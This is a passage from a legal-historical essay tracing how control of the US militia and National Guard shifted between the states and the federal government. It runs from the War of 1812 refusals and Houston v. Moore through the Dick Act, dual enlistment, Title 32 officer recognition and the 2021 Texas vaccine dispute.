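After the governors' refusals, neither state furnished the detachments. Congress had still provided no penalty for a governor who refused, and in 1820 Justice Johnson asked what law had provided, or could provide, a court-martial to try such a governor.

The act of 1795 let Madison bypass the governors by sending orders about an invasion directly to militia officers. But by Johnson's account, the federal government had always gone through the states when it wanted militia for general defense, and had kept its power to compel them in reserve. This custom gave the governors more influence than the act did.

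This was the first time the division clearly restrained the federal government. The governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut stopped the call before it reached their officers, who therefore never had to choose between the two governments. The loyalty of state-appointed officers, on which Hamilton had relied, played no part. The refusals also hurt the states that made them, since the President had wanted the men to defend the coast.

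If the usual account is right, some Vermont militia officers had to choose between their governor and their federal command in November 1813. Governor Martin Chittenden reportedly ordered home a Vermont brigade serving under that command at Plattsburgh, New York. Its officers reportedly refused, telling him that he had no authority over them while they were in federal service.

One brigade is weak evidence about militia officers in general. These men had already gone to another state to fight in a war that their governor opposed, so they were probably keener on it than most. Still, the episode counts against Hamilton and Randolph's expectation that officers would side with the government that appointed them. These officers obeyed the President instead of their governor. The better reading of clause 16 supported them, because the governor's command ends when federal service begins, but it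 remained unclear exactly when federal service began.

### Houston v. Moore and the road to the rendezvous

The Supreme Court took up the timing in a case about Robert Houston, a private in the Pennsylvania militia. On July 4, 1814, Secretary of War John Armstrong warned Pennsylvania's governor that peace in Europe had freed British ships and soldiers to fight in America. The President wanted several states to hold a combined 93,500 militiamen ready. The governor ordered out Pennsylvania's share, including Houston, but Houston did not march.

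A state court-martial fined Houston $96. Pennsylvania's chief justice, Tilghman, recounted in *Moore v. Houston* (1817) that Daniel Moore, a deputy federal marshal, took goods from Houston's store to pay the fine, and that Houston sued Moore, the members of the court-martial and others for trespass. Houston won the first trial, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the result, and he lost the second trial.

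In March 1814 Pennsylvania had passed its own law for men who, like Houston, did not obey the call. It copied the penalties in the federal act of 1795, provided for state courts-martial to impose them, and required the names of the men fined to be sent to the federal marshal. The fines went to the United States. Houston's lawyer argued that a man entered federal service as soon as he was drafted, so no state court could try him. He added that if a state could try such men, its governor could also pardon them. Moore's lawyers replied that Houston "was called, but not called forth", and that he remained in the state's militia until he obeyed.

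Justice Bushrod Washington, who delivered the U.S. Supreme Court's judgment, agreed with Moore's lawyers about when federal service began. He relied on the federal militia laws, which gave a man an allowance for the journey to the rendezvous, where the detachment assembled, but started his pay and his three months of service only when he arrived. Washington thought it close to absurd to treat a man as being in federal service when he had refused to enter it. Congress could have chosen an earlier moment, such as the draft or the order to the governor, but it had not.

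So Houston was still under Pennsylvania's military jurisdiction, and Washington held that its court-martial could apply the federal penalty because Congress had not reserved such trials for federal courts-martial. But he held that a state could not create its own penalty, because Congress had already legislated on the whole subject and two legislatures could not both impose their will on the same man for the same offense. If Congress had not legislated, the states could have organized, armed and disciplined their militias as they liked. John Marshall, by now chief justice, had told the Virginia convention much the same in 1788.

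Lawyers have to use this case carefully. Two justices thought Pennsylvania's law unconstitutional, and those who voted to uphold it did not accept all of Washington's reasons. Oldham's reading, which lets states add militia rules of their own, fits badly with Washington's opinion, which rejected the idea that a state law stands unless it directly contradicts a federal one. Oldham also quotes a statement in the report that the militia cannot come under martial law except in actual service, but that statement comes from the argument of Moore's lawyers, not from a justice's opinion.

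Justice Johnson supported the result for different reasons. A citizen owed allegiance to both governments, he wrote, and either could punish him for failing in his duty to it. He did not think that Houston had broken federal law. Armstrong's letter had only invited the governor to organize troops, and it would be strange for a private, many ranks below the governor, to have disobeyed a presidential order that the governor never received.

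Johnson also thought the Constitution deliberately made the federal government depend on the states for the militia's officers and training. If the states would not officer or train their men, "there is no power given to congress to supply the deficiency". This was one justice's opinion, but it matched what had happened since 1792. Congress could not replace militia officers who ignored the drill manual, even though it could change the manual itself.

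*Houston* gave the states power over men who had been ordered out but had not yet arrived, mostly to help enforce the federal call. Pennsylvania could punish a man for ignoring the President's request, but it could not protect him by declining to try him, because Justice Washington thought a federal court-martial could then try him instead. Congress could also limit the states' power by making federal service begin earlier.

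Johnson's point about orders and requests cast doubt on the federal government's right to collect some militia fines. A later legal opinion, in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 16*, concerned New Yorkers whom a federal court-martial had fined for staying away. Its author reasoned that they had disobeyed their governor, not the President, so the United States had no claim to the money. But he was unsure that the Supreme Court would agree after *Houston*.

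### Martin v. Mott and the President's judgment

In August 1814, Governor Daniel Tompkins ordered out part of New York's militia at the President's request. Jacob Mott, a private, was one of the New Yorkers who did not report for duty in New York City. That September, a federal general set up a court-martial made up of six militia officers. It did not try Mott until May 1818, more than three years after the war ended. It fined him $96, with a year in prison if he failed to pay. A deputy marshal named Martin seized some of his property, and Mott sued to get it back.

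Mott raised nineteen objections, and the New York courts ruled for him. One was that nobody had alleged the President had found an invasion or an imminent danger of one. In 1827 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the authority to decide whether the emergency has arisen "belongs exclusively to the President" and that his decision binds everybody else.

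Story gave several reasons:

- An invasion requires quick obedience. While officers and soldiers weigh the evidence for the President's decision, the enemy may succeed.
- If a senior officer could dispute the President's decision, so could every soldier below him. An officer who obeyed might also face a lawsuit, which he could win only by proving in court that the emergency had been real.
- The President may be relying on secret information, or on information that would not count as legal proof.
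- Congress had authorized the President to call as many men as "he may judge necessary". When a law lets someone act on his own opinion of certain facts, Story wrote, courts should treat him as the only judge of those facts. Congress had provided no appeal.

The argument is convincing for soldiers in the field but less so for governors. A governor who asks why the President wants his militia is in a different position from a private who hesitates in front of the enemy, and there are few governors to consult. The act of 1792 required a judge's notice before the President used militia against lawbreakers, and that requirement did not stop the march in 1794. Story's point about secrecy is the best answer to this objection, since a President who feared an invasion might not want to share his evidence with fifty officials or even with two hostile governors.

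The Court rejected the New England governors' position with little opposition. Story remarked that nobody in the case had seriously contested the President's right to decide, and New York's own Supreme Court had already accepted that right in an earlier case. The case also involved no refusal by a governor, because Governor Tompkins of New York had done what the President asked.

Story pointed to frequent elections, the watchfulness of Congress and the public virtue presumed in a President as safeguards against a President who abused the power. He did not mention the governors or their officers. He quoted a passage from Hamilton's Federalist No. 29 on why power over the militia belongs with responsibility for the common defense. In the same essay, Hamilton had told worried readers to trust in the states' power to choose the officers, but Story did not quote that part.

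Story also held that a requisition on a governor counts in law as an order from the President. A man who ignored the governor's resulting order therefore could not escape punishment by saying that the President had never ordered him to do anything. This answered Johnson's objection. It also meant that governors could no longer treat a polite letter from the War Department as a request they were free to decline.

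*Mott* therefore denied governors the power to judge whether an emergency existed, which Massachusetts and Connecticut had claimed. But Story based much of his reasoning on the wording of the 1795 act, and he described his conclusion as its true construction. Congress had once required notice from a judge, and nothing in the decision clearly prevented it from doing so again. In 2025 and 2026, judges were still arguing about how far courts can review the President's decision.

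The Court did not decide whether a regular officer could command militia, or what the President could do to a governor who still refused. Story wrote in 1833 that no competent court had ever settled the first question.

The states could still let the militia decline without refusing a federal order. After the War of 1812, in which the militia performed poorly, the states exempted more and more men from training and eventually stopped enrolling most of the men Congress had told them to enroll. According to the Heritage Foundation, they came to rely on volunteer companies, independent fraternal societies with state charters, while the rest of the militia went unorganized and untrained.

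## How secession, federal money and federal standards changed the states' power, 1861 to 1933

In April 1861 six governors refused President Lincoln's call for militia, and by mid-June four of their states had joined the rebellion the militia was meant to suppress. Seven slaveholding states had formed the Confederacy in February, and on April 12 its guns fired on Fort Sumter in South Carolina. In response, Lincoln called for 75,000 militia. His proclamation described the resistance as "combinations too powerful to be suppressed" by the courts and marshals, a phrase from the militia acts of the 1790s. In *Simon Cameron to Beriah Magoffin*, the letter sending the call to Kentucky's governor, the secretary of war relied on the same legislation. The men would serve for 90 days, about as long as the 1795 act allowed.

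The governors of Virginia, North Carolina, Tennessee, Arkansas, Kentucky and Missouri refused the call. Their legal position was weaker than Massachusetts's had been in 1812, because the Supreme Court had since held in *Martin v. Mott* that the President alone decides whether an emergency exists. Most simply denounced the call. Tennessee's governor said he would not send one man to coerce the South but would find 50,000 to defend it.

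In *April 17 Proclamation by Governor John Letcher*, Virginia's governor argued that the seven Confederate states had taken back the powers they once gave the Union and had become a foreign country. Only Congress can declare war, so in his view Lincoln could not raise a force against them on his own authority. The argument avoids *Mott* because it does not question the President's judgment of the facts. But it assumes that a state can leave the Union by its own decision, which was the point in dispute. Virginia's convention voted 88 to 55 to secede the same day, according to spirit61.info's *A Proclamation by the Governor of Virginia* (2025).

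Under the act of 1795, Lincoln could have bypassed Virginia's governor and sent orders directly to the state's militia officers, but Virginia was about to secede.

### Whose side the militia took

Hamilton had promised in 1788 that state-appointed officers would give the states the greater influence over the militia, and in the seceding states that is roughly what happened. When Congress met in July 1861, it complained in the preamble to a military law that "organized bodies of men" had seized federal forts, arsenals, custom-houses and navy yards. Many of these men belonged to militia companies whose officers held state commissions. The regular army, whose officers the President appointed, did not split in this way. Paul Renard notes in a dissertation on the Union army's officers that no regular regiment went over to the Confederacy.

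The commissions are one possible explanation for the difference. Another is that a Virginia militia company was full of Virginians, while most of the regulars were serving far away on the western frontier. Kentucky and Missouri help to separate the two explanations. Both governors refused the call as bluntly as Virginia's did, but neither state seceded, and an early federal count (later revised) credited Kentucky with 75,514 men in the Union forces and Missouri with 104,834. Even Virginia supplied 31,882, although that figure includes the counties that became West Virginia.

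So a governor could withhold his state's militia organization from Lincoln, but he could not stop men from volunteering. His power over the officers was most effective where the population already agreed with him.

Madison had expected the states' officers to provide a second chain of command against a federal government that turned tyrannical. In 1861 that chain of command served states that were leaving the Union to protect slavery. Clause 16 lets the states appoint the officers however they intend to use them, so anyone who values the clause as a restraint on bad presidents has to count its use in secession as a drawback.

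### Volunteers under governors' commissions

Ninety days of service was far too short for this war. On July 22, the day after the Union lost the first Battle of Bull Run, the U.S. Congress authorized Lincoln to accept up to 500,000 volunteers for terms of six months to three years. The volunteers would serve under army regulations in regiments of ten companies, each with 64 to 82 privates. The President would announce how many men he wanted from each state, in rough proportion to population.

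The volunteers were something between militia and regular soldiers. Congress authorized their use for the same three purposes for which it may call forth the militia, and also to protect public property. Governors commissioned each regiment's officers, from colonel down. The President, with the Senate's consent, appointed up to six major generals and eighteen brigadier generals. Madison had proposed almost the same split for the militia in 1787, but the Convention voted it down.

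In July 1861 Congress also let the President accept volunteers from a state whose authorities refused to furnish them, and commission their officers himself. Until then, if a governor turned down a call, the President had to find willing militia officers in that state. Now a governor who refused lost the right to choose the officers. Clause 16 would have been an obstacle if these men had been militia in the strict sense, so Congress was presumably relying on its separate power to raise armies.

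The governors also lost the final say over whether officers they had chosen kept their commissions. A general commanding a department or a detached army could appoint a board of three to five officers to examine the conduct and ability of any volunteer officer reported to it. If the board found against him and the President approved, he lost his commission. No one whose rank or promotion depended on the result could sit on the board. An officer could now lose his post for incompetence as well as disobedience, and the board's members did not have to hold state commissions.

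### How good were the governors' officers?

Historians are mostly critical of how the states chose officers. Renard writes that most militia officers before the war got their posts through patronage, and that patronage, wealth and popularity were poor ways to choose wartime officers. FromThePage's *Military Procedures & Events* adds that governors had the formal power to appoint colonels but usually accepted the man the regiment had elected. Officers then found it hard to discipline the men who had elected them. The July act had extended elections to vacancies, but Congress soon repealed that provision and let the governors fill them.

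While raising a cavalry regiment in late 1862, Colonel John Irvin Gregg complained about the patronage system. He said that anyone who wanted to raise a company could get an order from the state's adjutant general and then offer a lieutenancy to whoever brought in enough recruits. Every company officer in his regiment, he said, had got his post without regard to military ability. Small but Important Riots' *Examination Boards* (2019), a history of the boards based on their surviving records, quotes his complaint.

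The 1st New Jersey Cavalry was an especially bad case. Its colonel, William Halsted, was a lawyer and politician of nearly 70. His son was the regiment's quartermaster and his cousin one of its majors. The officers took sides between Halsted and his lieutenant colonel, and a soldier wrote to his hometown newspaper that the regiment would be worthless until every senior officer had gone. After a board reported against Halsted, he and his cousin lost their posts on the same day. The governor then appointed an English outsider, who within weeks sent eight more officers to be examined.

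General William Averell, who sat on several boards, thought that they did the cavalry immense good by getting rid of idle officers with influential friends. The surviving records are more mixed:

- In the 1st Pennsylvania Cavalry, five officers apparently resigned rather than appear. The lieutenant colonel did appear, and the board found him almost wholly ignorant of cavalry tactics.
- Five officers of the 1st Michigan Cavalry knew little about tactics either, but the board blamed their superiors, who had never held a class or a drill for officers. It asked to examine them again in a month. Small but Important Riots found no sign that anyone did.
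- The colonel of the 8th Pennsylvania Cavalry tried to have six of his officers examined during a struggle for control of the regiment. A board examined him instead and he lost his post by the end of the year, while all six kept theirs.

Small but Important Riots concludes that colonels soon used the boards against competent officers they disliked. The surviving records are scattered and these cases come from the cavalry, so we cannot tell how often this happened. Prejudice may also have contributed, because many regular officers despised volunteers. General George McClellan wanted to examine every volunteer cavalry officer, including those who had drawn no complaints.

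Governors could still undo an officer's removal by appointing him to another vacancy, because the act of July 1861 did not include a temporary ban on new commissions like the one in the act of 1795. A board had one New York cavalry officer discharged after deciding that he had learned almost nothing in five years as a regular, but he soon received another commission in the same regiment and rose to captain.

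But a governor could not take back a commission. In early 1863 Lieutenant Colonel Henry Davies of the 2nd New York Cavalry returned a captain's commission that the state had issued to one of his lieutenants. He protested that the man had joined from civilian life only months earlier and had earned his first commission by recruiting. New York's adjutant general answered that the governor had no power to annul the new commission.

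The War Department chose officers differently for the army's Black regiments, most of which it raised from 1863 onward. Renard describes this as the army's first systematic attempt to select officers for their military knowledge and combat experience. Soldiers of any rank, and civilians with references, could apply, and many had to pass a hard examination in tactics, regulations and history. Only about 53 percent of the candidates examined by the Washington board in 1863 passed. The examinations were an imperfect test, since some experienced soldiers could fight well but could not recite the details of drill. Federal selection reduced local favoritism, but the War Department brought its own prejudices to it, driving out or demoting most of the few Black officers already serving and reserving nearly all the commissions for white men.

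### The Dick Act: drill in return for money

After the Civil War most state militias lapsed. Later in the century many states revived them by organizing volunteer units to put down labor strikes, and usually called these units the National Guard. Opponents argued that the units violated the act of 1792 and the constitutional ban on states keeping "troops". The courts disagreed, partly because Guardsmen were not professional soldiers. Many Guardsmen volunteered for the Spanish-American War of 1898 and performed poorly, according to the Heritage Foundation. The federal government now wanted a reserve for the army, and the Guard lobbied to become that reserve.

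Congress gave it that job in stages, beginning with *An Act To promote the efficiency of the militia* (1903), usually called the Dick Act. The table shows how the terms changed.

| | Acts of 1792 and 1795 | Dick Act, 1903 | Amendment of 1908 | National Defense Act, 1916 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drills a year | Left to the states | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Days of camp or field training a year | Left to the states | 5 | 5 | 15 |
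| Longest federal service | Three months in a year | Nine months | To the end of a man's enlistment or commission | For Guardsmen drafted into the army, the length of the war |
| President's orders | To any militia officer | To any militia officer | To militia officers, through the governor | To drafted Guardsmen as army soldiers |
| Federal test for officers whom a state appoints | None | None | None | Required for federal recognition |

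The Dick Act gave the organized militia five years to adopt the army's organization, weapons and discipline. In return, the secretary of war would give it the army's standard rifles for free. If his inspectors found a state's force fit for the field, he could also use the state's share of an annual federal grant to pay for its camps, where the men would earn regular army pay. To qualify for its share, a state that accepted federal arms had to require the drills and camp days listed in the table and have every unit inspected.

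This got around the gap that Justice William Johnson had pointed out in *Houston v. Moore*. In 1903 Congress still could not compel a governor to drill his militia, but it could now make neglect expensive. Before the act, a governor who let his companies go without drill risked little except a poor force. Afterwards, he stood to lose rifles and camp pay, which his legislature would then have to fund.

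A governor who took the federal money still kept a good deal of freedom. He could excuse particular units from the drills and camps. Army instructors came only when he asked for them, and he could have them sent away. Units joined the army's maneuvers only at his request, although the regular commander of a post kept his command even when visiting militia officers outranked him. Most importantly, the act set no qualifications for the officers he appointed. It created examinations for people who wanted commissions in future volunteer forces, but it exempted militia units that volunteered as a body and units whose officers a governor appointed.

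The federal government also got better information about the militia. In the 1790s the President had depended on the states' own returns. Now officers chosen by the secretary of war inspected the militia at least once a year, and the secretary sent Congress an abstract of the states' reports, so a state that performed badly could not easily hide it.

The governors' greatest loss was over the length of federal service, since the President could now hold their men for nine months instead of three. He could still send his call to any militia officer he chose. An officer or private who failed to report faced a court-martial made up only of militia officers.

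### Service abroad, 1908 to 1912

The amendment that the U.S. Congress (1908) passed five years later allowed up to $2 million a year for arms, uniforms and equipment, on top of the existing grant. In return, from January 1910 the Guard had to match the regular army's organization, weapons and discipline, with any peacetime exceptions the secretary of war allowed. The President could now keep militiamen until their enlistments ran out and use them "either within or without the territory of the United States". Congress also promised to call the organized militia before raising any volunteers.

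Some of the changes favored the states. The President now had to send his orders through the governor, whereas the Dick Act had let him write directly to any officer. The amendment did not say whether the governor could refuse to pass the order on. Story's reasoning in *Mott* suggests the governor could not, because a request to a governor already counted in law as the President's order. The President could also call the militia to enforce the law only if he was unable to do so "with the regular forces at his command". Judges were arguing about the meaning of both requirements again in 2025. Militia officers lost exclusive control of courts-martial in federal service but still had to make up a majority of each court.

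The change allowing service abroad met a legal objection. In February 1912 Attorney General George Wickersham advised that the President could not send the militia to a foreign country as part of an occupying army, because he thought a foreign occupation fitted none of the three purposes in clause 15. American courts and marshals do not enforce federal law abroad, an insurrection against the United States happens at home, and an occupation does not usually repel an invasion.

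The attorney general's opinion was only advice, and Congress did not have to agree with it, but it considerably strengthened the governors' position. From 1908 a governor had to expect that the President might send his regiments overseas. After the opinion, a governor who said the President could not do this had the support of the federal government's own chief lawyer, which was more useful than anything the New England governors had gained in 1812.

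The opinion also made the Guard much less valuable to the army, which was equipping it as a reserve but could not send it to a foreign war. Guard officers who wanted the Guard to be that reserve had no reason to welcome the opinion either. Within five years Congress had found a way to send Guardsmen to France.

### The 1916 act and federal recognition

The National Defense Act of 1916 changed the states' control of officers more than any earlier law. According to the Heritage Foundation, a state that wanted federal money could appoint only officers who met federal standards. It also had to dismiss any officer who lost federal recognition, the federal government's finding that he met those standards. A more elaborate version of this system is still in use.

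Before the act, a governor could make a political ally a colonel in the Guard, and the War Department could do nothing about it in peacetime. Afterwards the governor still signed the commission, but the army could refuse to recognize the officer, and a governor who insisted put the state's funding at risk. Recognition also dealt with a weakness of the 1861 boards, because a governor could no longer reappoint an officer the army had rejected and expect the federal government to keep paying.

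Under this system, the army could reject the governor's candidate but could not appoint its own, and the governor could then pick someone else who qualified. A governor with many qualified supporters therefore lost very little. The rule most hurt governors who wanted officers for reasons the army did not share, such as their popularity with the men or their loyalty to the governor.

Officers and men also had to swear an oath to both the United States and their state, and to obey both the President and the governor. In 1788 the Virginia delegate Clay had warned that militia officers would be sworn to federal authority, and by 1916 his warning had nearly come true.

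The act roughly doubled the required drills and tripled the days of field training. It also introduced federal pay for ordinary drills at home, which gave Guardsmen a personal reason to keep their units in good standing with Washington. If a governor gave up federal support, his own soldiers would lose that pay.

### The draft and the power to raise armies

Recognition worked through funding, so a state could in theory avoid it by giving up the money. The other important part of the 1916 act, the draft, left states no such choice. Once Congress had authorized a force larger than the regular army, the President could draft members of the Guard into the army for the length of the war, and they ceased to be militia as soon as they were drafted.

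Article I, Section 8 of the Constitution contains the Militia Clauses (clauses 15 and 16) and also clause 12, which lets Congress "raise and support Armies". Clause 12 reserves nothing to the states, though it limits each grant of money for armies to two years. If a Guardsman enters federal service as a militiaman, the limits in clauses 15 and 16 still apply to him. If Congress drafts him into the army, he serves under clause 12 and the government can send him anywhere. The draft removed the objection that Wickersham had raised in 1912.

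In 1917 the President drafted the Guard in this way, and Congress also conscripted other men directly into the army. The Supreme Court upheld conscription in the *Selective Draft Law Cases* of January 1918. Men convicted of failing to register for the draft brought the cases, and no governor joined them as a challenger. They argued, among other things, that Congress could not use the army to escape the constitutional limits on the militia.

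Chief Justice Edward White rejected this for a unanimous Court. He treated the power to raise armies as complete in itself and as covering the men who made up the militia. The Militia Clauses gave Congress another way to use those men without putting them in an army, and did not limit its power over the army.

The text strongly supports White, since clause 12 contains no exception for militiamen. But his reading weakens clause 15, because nearly every able-bodied man of military age was then legally in the militia. If Congress can move all of them into the army by statute, the three purposes in clause 15 restrain the government only when it chooses to call them militia. The Heritage Foundation describes the complete federal takeover of the militia as "prickly with doubt", a phrase it takes from a 1917 article by S. T. Ansell.

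The draft changed the governors' position much more than losing the argument in *Mott* had. In 1812 a call needed their cooperation in practice, and in 1861 they could withhold a state's organized regiments. In 1917 a governor had no part in the process. The soldiers left his command as individuals, and clause 16 gave him no say over who led them next.

### Dual enlistment, 1933

The draft was also a clumsy way to bring the Guard into the army. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces explains that Guardsmen did not enter the army as units and did not automatically return to the militia when they left it. A state could therefore send off a trained regiment and, after the war, get back only some veterans, whom it would have to recruit again.

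Congress solved this in 1933 by making every Guardsman enlist twice. He joined the National Guard of his state, which was its organized militia, and the National Guard of the United States, which had the same members but was a permanent reserve of the army. Lawyers often describe the two enlistments as hats. A sergeant wearing his state hat serves under his governor, and the Militia Clauses apply. When he is ordered to active duty, the government treats him as a soldier whom Congress has raised under clause 12. He returns to his state role when his active duty ends.

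The states gained from this because their units could now leave together under officers the men already knew, and return to the governor together. The draft had done less to protect the local knowledge that Oliver Ellsworth and Luther Martin had valued in 1787. But a governor's men now belonged to a federal reserve even in peacetime. Before 1933, the President had to draft them out of the militia to use them as soldiers of the army. After that, they were already enlisted in the reserve, and once Congress had authorized a larger force, he needed only to order them to duty.

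Critics find National Guard members' second, federal enlistment hard to reconcile with the Constitution. The courts had accepted the Guard as militia because its members were part-time soldiers. Dual enlistment places these same part-time soldiers in one of the nation's "armies", a word that arguably meant professionals in 1787. Both descriptions may be defensible, but the government benefits from being able to use whichever one it needs.

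### What the states lost, and what they had failed to do

The Heritage Foundation concludes that the Militia Clauses have little practical effect under dual enlistment, and that in practice the federal government almost completely controls the choice of officers. The essay for the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces calls the laws that achieved this "legal gimmicks". On this view, the states kept the formal roles they were given in 1787, including the governor's signing of commissions, but lost the power that went with them.

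This argument is persuasive about war, especially foreign war, but less so about peacetime. A governor in 1934 still commanded his Guard at home and chose its officers from everyone who could meet the army's standard. He also had better soldiers. A governor facing a flood or a riot would probably have preferred the Guard of 1933 to the militia of 1833. Army Times' *Who owns the National Guard?* describes the relationship as a bargain in which the states gave up autonomy for federal money and got highly trained forces for use at home.

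The states also helped shape these changes. *The Evolution of U.S. Military Policy from the Constitution to the Present* (Zeigler, Evans and colleagues, 2020) traces the laws of 1903 to 1940 to long debates and compromises in Congress. The Guard's lobbying to become the army's reserve fits that account. Its members wanted equipment, pay and a place in the next war, and they could lose all three if a governor defended his independence too strictly.

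Both legal essays criticize the original division almost as much as they criticize the laws that got around it. They argue that splitting control of the militia weakened political accountability and left much of the militia untrained for a century. Congress could blame the states for missing its standards, and the states could reply that Congress had given them no money. Voters who disliked musters had little reason to punish either. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' essay says there is no political support for restoring the original division.

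The history supports the complaint that the militia was poorly trained, but it does not prove that divided command was the cause. In 1903 Congress left the appointment of officers to the states, yet it required any state that wanted federal money to promise 24 drills a year. Maryland's militia had once met only four times a year. If federal pay and inspection could secure more drills without changing who appointed the officers, the old militia's main problem may have been that nobody paid for its training or inspected it. Congress could have provided both pay and inspection in 1792 without taking away any of the power that clause 16 gave the governors.

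Congress attached conditions to federal equipment in 1903 and set conditions on officers in 1916. The 1916 conditions were much easier to impose because the states already depended on the equipment. By 1933 a state could still reject federal standards by giving up federal money, but it would then have had to arm, pay and train a separate militia at its own expense.

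## Who appoints, trains and punishes in today's National Guard

In the 1790s Maryland's governor and council could make almost any man a militia captain. The governor still chooses the state's National Guard captains, but the Army or the Air Force must now accept them too. Congress set this procedure in Title 32 of the U.S. Code, the part of federal law that covers the Guard.

### How a sergeant becomes an officer

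If a governor wants to make a sergeant in the Army National Guard a lieutenant, the sergeant is eligible because she already belongs to the Guard. Section 305 of Title 32 of the U.S. Code also admits members of the armed forces, former officers, honorably discharged soldiers, graduates of the service academies and people certified by their instructor in the regular forces. Other civilians can become officers only in technical or staff branches, and they need special qualifications. A governor therefore cannot put a friend with no military background in command of an infantry company.

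Section 307 of the U.S. Code, *Federal recognition of officers*, also requires a vacancy in a federally recognized unit, which stops a governor from inventing posts for supporters. The sergeant must have the qualifications that the secretary of the Army has set for that rank, branch and position. She must also take an oath of office and pass an examination of her "physical, moral, and professional fitness", whose content the President prescribes.

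A board of three officers decides whether a governor's choice is fit to serve. The secretary picks them from the regular Army, from the Guard in its role as a federal reserve, or from both, so they could all be regulars. Congress doesn't guarantee a seat to officers with state commissions, whereas in the 1790s only militia officers could try a militia officer who had disobeyed the President.

The sergeant can take the examination before the governor appoints her. If she passes, the chief of the National Guard Bureau, the federal office that deals with the state Guards, may give her a certificate. If the governor appoints her within the next two years, she is entitled to federal recognition with no further examination except a physical. This lets governors find out whether the Army will accept someone before making the appointment. An Army Reserve officer who moves to the Guard at the same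 rank does not have to go before the board.

A Guard officer is also a reserve officer of the Army, and that second appointment comes from the President. While a new lieutenant waits for it, the secretary can grant her temporary recognition for up to a year and can withdraw it at any time. The President alone appoints reserve officers up to lieutenant colonel, but he needs the Senate's consent from colonel upward.

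The states still appoint the Guard's generals, as Roger Sherman insisted they should in 1787. But the President and the Senate can now deny a general appointed by a governor the federal rank that normally goes with the job.

When the governor later promotes the lieutenant to fill a vacancy, the lieutenant must take another examination for recognition at the higher rank. The Army can therefore refuse to recognize her as a captain even though it recognized her as a lieutenant.

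### When the Army says no

A governor's commission does not make someone a Guard officer unless the Army also recognizes that person. Notes to the U.S. Code describe individual recognition as "necessary to membership as an officer". If the Army refuses, the governor can choose somebody else, as under the 1916 act.

A governor can also appoint his candidate to a force outside the Guard. Section 109 of Title 32 lets a state keep a separate defense force, such as the Texas State Guard, under its own laws and with officers who answer only to the state. The President cannot call such a force into the armed forces, and Title 32 does not require its officers to pass a federal board. But its members get no federal pay, so the state has to fund the force itself. Nobody in a military reserve, including the National Guard, may join.

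The Army can also withdraw recognition from an officer it has accepted. Under section 323 of the U.S. Code, *Withdrawal of Federal recognition*, a board of officers who outrank her can investigate her fitness at any time. If the board finds against her and the President approves, she loses federal recognition. These boards closely resemble the ones Congress created for volunteer officers in 1861, but the law now states what happens to her state appointment. Section 324 requires the Guard to discharge her, and the official with the power to appoint her must issue the discharge certificate, so a governor may have to sign the discharge of an officer he wanted to keep.

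Only a state can appoint a Guard officer, but either the state or the federal government can end the officer's career. States can dismiss officers under their own laws, and the U.S. Code's *Army National Guard of the United States and Air National Guard* allows the secretary of the Army or the Air Force to withdraw federal recognition from an officer who has been absent without leave for three months.

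Clause 16 reserves the appointment of officers to the states but does not mention their removal, which helps the federal government defend this system. Still, a governor's power to appoint officers is weaker if the Army can undo the choice. How much weaker depends largely on whether the Army removes officers because they cannot do the job or because they sided with their governor. The vaccine dispute in Texas raised a version of that question.

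### Who trains the Guard

Congress has kept the old division of training almost word for word. The U.S. Code's *Training generally* (section 501) requires the Army Guard's discipline to match the Army's and the states to conduct the training. *Required drills and field exercises*, also in the Code, still sets the 48 drills and 15 days of field training that Congress adopted in 1916. In 1903 a governor could excuse a unit from its drills, but now only the secretary of the Army or the Air Force can.

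The states decide where their units have their headquarters, but section 104 of the U.S. Code, *Units*, requires the units to match those of the Army or the Air Force, apart from peacetime exceptions that the two secretaries allow. Maryland, for example, cannot decide on its own to organize its engineers differently. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld federal training duty abroad without governors' consent, so a governor cannot insist that all training happen under state command.

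### Three kinds of duty

Guard members swear to obey both the President and the governor, with neither ranked above the other, so whose orders they follow on a given day depends on their duty status.

| | State active duty | Title 32 status | Federal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands | The governor | The governor | The President |
| Who pays | The state | The federal government | The federal government |
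| Whose military law applies | The state's | The state's, with courts-martial on the Army or Air Force model | Federal law, chiefly the Uniform Code of Military Justice |
| A typical use | Flood relief at the state's expense | Weekend drills and annual training | A deployment overseas |

Under section 326 (included in the U.S. Code's *Discharge of officers; termination of appointment*), National Guard courts-martial outside federal service follow Army and Air Force procedures, but state law sets the punishments. This applies both on state active duty and in Title 32 status.

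Title 32 status causes most of the difficulty. A soldier at a weekend drill takes orders from the governor but draws federal pay and must meet federal standards. The governor, who commands her, and the Army, which pays her, can disagree about those standards.

### An officer with two commanders

Normally the state releases a Guard member from its service when she goes on federal active duty, and takes her back afterwards. In 2003 Congress made an exception for officers, who can stay in state service while on federal active duty under section 325 if the President authorizes it and the governor consents. Such an officer, called a dual-status commander, can lead Guard units for the governor and federal troops for the President in the same operation.

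One early use was probably security for the 2004 party conventions, since President George W. Bush issued a memorandum about them that July delegating his power to authorize the arrangement. At first the officer had to command a Guard unit. Congress dropped that condition in 2008 and allowed the President and a governor to agree in advance, so that a replacement would be ready if the commander could not continue.

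In 1812 the Massachusetts justices could not say who would command if militia and regulars formed one army. A dual-status commander is a practical answer, because troops from both forces can follow one officer's plan. But she must keep the two chains of command separate. Giving her orders does not give the governor authority over federal troops, or the President authority over troops in state service.

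Congress did not say in section 325 what a dual-status commander should do if the President and the governor give her incompatible orders. Such conflicts may be rare because both must agree to her appointment, but that requirement also makes the arrangement least likely to exist when they are in a serious quarrel.

### The vaccine order

On August 24, 2021, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin ordered members of the armed forces to take a COVID-19 vaccine, including Guard members who were not in federal service. The next day Governor Greg Abbott of Texas issued an order barring government bodies from requiring anyone to take one. He later said the order covered the Texas National Guard.

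A soldier who was happy to have the vaccine could satisfy both men. One who refused was disobeying a federal order, but his actual commander, the governor, said nobody could force him. In November Austin told the Army and the Air Force to work out what to do about Guard members who stayed unvaccinated. According to Oldham, the government eventually threatened five consequences:

- courts-martial;
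- discharge from the Guard;
- exclusion from drills, training and other duties;
- loss of the individual member's pay;
- loss of federal funds for the state.

Abbott sued in January 2022. He conceded that Congress could set readiness requirements for the Texas Guard and that the vaccine order was one. But he argued that the Constitution barred the federal government from enforcing such a requirement itself against soldiers under his command, so he challenged the first four consequences and accepted the fifth. He also argued that the order was arbitrary under administrative law.

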